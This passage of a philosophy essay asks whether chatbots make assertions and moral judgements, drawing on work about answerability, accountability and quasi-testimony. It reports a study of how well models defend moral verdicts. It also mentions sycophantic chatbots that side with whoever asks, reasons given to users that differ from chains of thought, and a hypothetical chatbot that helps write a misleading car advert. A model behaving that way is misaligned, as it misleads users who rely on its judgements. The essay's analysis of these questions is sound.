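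But "playing the game" can mean just making the right moves, or it can also mean taking on the obligations that come with them. A computer can play poker very well without being able to owe anybody money. Similarly, a chatbot may make the right moves in an argument without owing anyone a defence of what it said. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* (2026) draws this distinction and concludes that sophisticated behaviour can't by itself make a model a participant.

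Freiman and Miller (2020) look for a middle position in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* An airline employee who announces a gate change over a loudspeaker makes an assertion. When a computer makes the same announcement, passengers learn the same thing in much the same way, so it seems odd to say that nothing like an assertion took place. Freiman and Miller call such an output quasi-testimony if, by design, it seems enough like human testimony to its recipients and conforms to a norm similar to the one that would govern human testimony in that setting. Passengers can then have "quasi-trust" in the announcement, expecting it to meet a standard rather than merely predicting that it will be right.

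Freiman and Miller listed four ways in which machines differed from human speakers. Machines weren't playful, couldn't leave their scripts, lacked moral worth, and made errors no human would make, such as charging a driver $81 billion for a tank of petrol. Chatbots have largely overcome the first two limits, and Freiman and Miller said they would have to rethink the idea if machines changed in such ways.

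Their definition is still useful for moral verdicts, because it sets a standard that a chatbot can fail. If Nadia and her buyer each asked a human adviser about the sale, they would expect him to judge the plan, not side with whoever was asking. A chatbot that sides with whoever describes the quarrel sounds like such an adviser but doesn't meet that norm, so its verdict isn't even quasi-testimony.

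### Questioning the models

"Responsible" can mean answerable or accountable, and the poker example shows the difference. Someone is answerable if they are open to requests for reasons and can defend, revise or withdraw the claim in reply, which researchers can test by asking questions. Someone is accountable, as in Darwall's theory of obligation, if they are subject to demands that another person has the authority to make and are open to blame for ignoring them.

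Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) measured the answerability of nine models, though their title, *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, calls it accountability. They used 200 dilemmas in which neither option is clearly better, and each model could answer in its own words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then identified the type of argument the model had used, from a catalogue by the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and his colleagues. Each type has its own critical questions. For example, someone who argues from consequences should be able to say how likely those consequences are.

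Claude rewrote the questions to fit the dilemma, and the model under test answered them. Claude and GPT-5.4 then separately marked each defence on whether its claims were reasonable to believe, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient to support it. They didn't mark the verdict, so a model that argued from duty and one that argued from outcomes could both do well. They agreed on whether a defence had failed about 90% of the time, and a person settled the other cases.

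About 18% of the defences failed on at least one point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 55% of the time and Llama 3.3 failed 51% of the time, and together they produced two-thirds of the failures. The other seven models failed between 1% and 13% of the time. Llama's rate is partly an artefact, because the model often ignored the required answer format. GPT-5.4 judged Claude's defences about as severely as Claude did on the point where they mostly failed, so Claude's rate isn't due to harsh self-marking.

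The models hardly ever gave irrelevant answers, and they contradicted or abandoned their original argument in only 2% of cases. Most failures came from giving too little support, usually because the model had started to hedge. Poorly supported defences were about as long as well supported ones, but contained about 50% more hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps".

It is hard to say whether hedging is a fault. When Tom learns that the buyer has read the garage's report, he ought to qualify his verdict. Henselmans and colleagues accept that their marking can't distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one. Their questions weren't supposed to introduce new facts, so the models didn't have Tom's reason to qualify their verdicts. But a good question can still expose an existing weakness, and Claude may have been the most willing to admit one. Tests in which some questions reveal an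 important fact and others only apply pressure would help to distinguish justified concessions from evasive ones.

Henselmans and colleagues also questioned the models separately about their chains of thought and the explanations they gave to users. All eight models whose chains of thought the team could assess defended them slightly better than their explanations, but the models had an advantage when doing so because they could see both texts. Each model used different types of argument in its chain of thought and its explanation on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the chains of thought and 16% of the explanations. So if Nadia asks the chatbot why her plan is dishonest, it may give her the reasons that are easiest to defend in a short answer.

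A good defence also doesn't show that a model holds the view it defends, since a barrister can argue well for either side. The same research group had found that models' choices changed with the wording of a story, and it concludes that a model can defend a verdict without being able to keep it stable. A further test would be to ask each model to defend the opposite verdict. If it did equally well, its first defence would be evidence of its skill in argument but little evidence of its judgement.

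Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, doubts that chatbots can fully answer for their claims, even when they argue well. He starts from Habermas's view that people justify norms through real discussion. Each participant claims that what she says is true, that it is right by shared norms and that she is sincere. Monti thinks these claims depend, respectively, on relations to the physical world, to a society of peers and to an inner life, and that a chatbot lacks all three. It therefore gives a communicative performance without being a communicative agent. If a chatbot convinces Nadia of something, she comes to believe it, but no one else in the conversation shares her conviction.

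Monti also points out that a chatbot can change its answer when a user challenges it but can't revise the guidelines its developer has set. If the developer bans a word, the chatbot can't get the ban lifted by using the word and contesting the rule. But the power to change rules seems too strict a test of whether something can answer for a claim. A court clerk can't change the rules, but he can explain them and say that one is unjust. A chatbot can write such a criticism too, unless its developer has trained it not to. In that case Monti has a good point, because a speaker who can't question a rule can't properly defend a verdict that depends on it.

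### Something to lose

Accountability requires more than good answers. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn argue that only something that others can sanction can make assertions. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, quotes the three conditions they consider. People must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think the chatbots they examined fail the last condition because the chatbots have no interests, so nothing can be good or bad for them. Schlangen (2025) says something similar about commitments in general: "If it cannot have consequences when broken, it's not a commitment."

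Memory alone wouldn't meet this demand. If the chatbot kept a record of its verdict on the car, Nadia could come back a week later and ask it to explain the verdict, which would make it more answerable. But keeping a record isn't enough to make something open to blame, since diaries keep records too and people don't blame them for what they contain.

A lasting identity would help people to know what they were blaming. At present they could be blaming the conversation, the trained model behind millions of conversations, or the product, which keeps its name when the company replaces the model. Suppose one copy of a model tells Nadia that her plan is dishonest while another tells her buyer that the plan is fine. It isn't obvious that either copy should apologise for the other. A bank can owe you an apology after every employee who dealt with you has left, so the problem isn't hopeless, although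 a bank also has money and a reputation to lose.

Sanctions come closest to making an AI answerable for its moral claims. Users already give bad answers a thumbs-down, and developers can train a model to avoid such answers. Developers could also give an agent a credibility score and withdraw interesting or important work when the score fell. The agent would then be sensitive to its standing, and a functionalist might say that it had something to lose. Others would say that a falling score is no worse for the agent than a falling temperature is for a thermometer, unless the agent has a welfare of its own. But it would be strange to make an agent capable of suffering mainly so that people can blame it.

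Sanctions could also make an AI's judgement worse, because users who penalised verdicts they disliked would encourage sycophancy. To improve its judgement, they would have to penalise bad reasons instead.

Löhr thinks we can hold the company accountable, rather than the AI, when a voice assistant orders socks instead of chocolate, since the customer's contract is with the seller. He thinks this fails for much of what a chatbot says. When Tom tells Nadia something false, he owes an apology to her in particular. If a chatbot that is still learning about its user makes an ordinary mistake, the company hasn't sold a faulty product, and its engineers neither chose the sentence nor could have predicted it. Löhr concludes that we must either extend the idea of responsibility to chatbots or accept that they don't really speak, which would leave us without words for what they do.

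The second option isn't as bad as he suggests. Heinrichs and Knell observe that people say "the thermometer says" without thinking that thermometers make claims, and Freiman and Miller's term "quasi-testimony" describes the sort of thing Löhr has in mind. A company can also be accountable for a pattern in its chatbot's answers without being accountable for each sentence. No one at the company judged Nadia's plan, so nobody there can defend that verdict as their own. But if the chatbot regularly tells sellers that hiding faults is fine, the company should answer for having released it.

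### If nobody asks

These points can be used to argue that a chatbot makes no moral judgements at all. Brandom applies his account to judging as well as asserting, so on his view judging already involves taking responsibility for a claim. If a machine can't take responsibility, it can't judge, even silently.

But Ruth told nobody about Daniel, so nobody on the bus kept her score or could criticise her for being unfair to him. If she made a moral judgement anyway, a machine's failure to make genuine assertions doesn't show that it can't judge.

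A follower of Brandom can reply that Ruth could have answered if someone had asked. She would have described the waiter's face, and she would have withdrawn her verdict if she had learned that he was Daniel's brother and in on the joke. This is a good reply, and it explains why the parrot doesn't judge that anything is red. But a chatbot can also answer if someone asks, so the reply rules out machines only if judges must be accountable as well as able to answer.

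Suppose a woman lies alone in hospital with an hour to live and concludes that she treated her sister unfairly. She is too weak to speak, so nobody will ever find out what she thought or hold her to it. She has still made a moral judgement, which makes it hard to believe that such judgements require accountability to others. A defender of accountability could reply that her conclusion counts as a moral judgement only because she has lived among people who held her to what she said, just as a burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it. That requirement would exclude current chatbots, but the fact that people learn to judge in this way is not enough to support it.

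Accountability therefore seems more important for telling people what is right, especially when they will rely on it, than for judging. Answerability is more plausibly part of judging, but it takes more than a fluent reply. Ruth would have answered with the grounds on which she condemned Daniel, and she would have held herself to the verdict when nobody was asking. Nadia's chatbot would be much like the child who announces a fire and goes on playing if it called her plan dishonest and then, ten minutes later and with no new information that changed the case, wrote an advert that said "drives perfectly".
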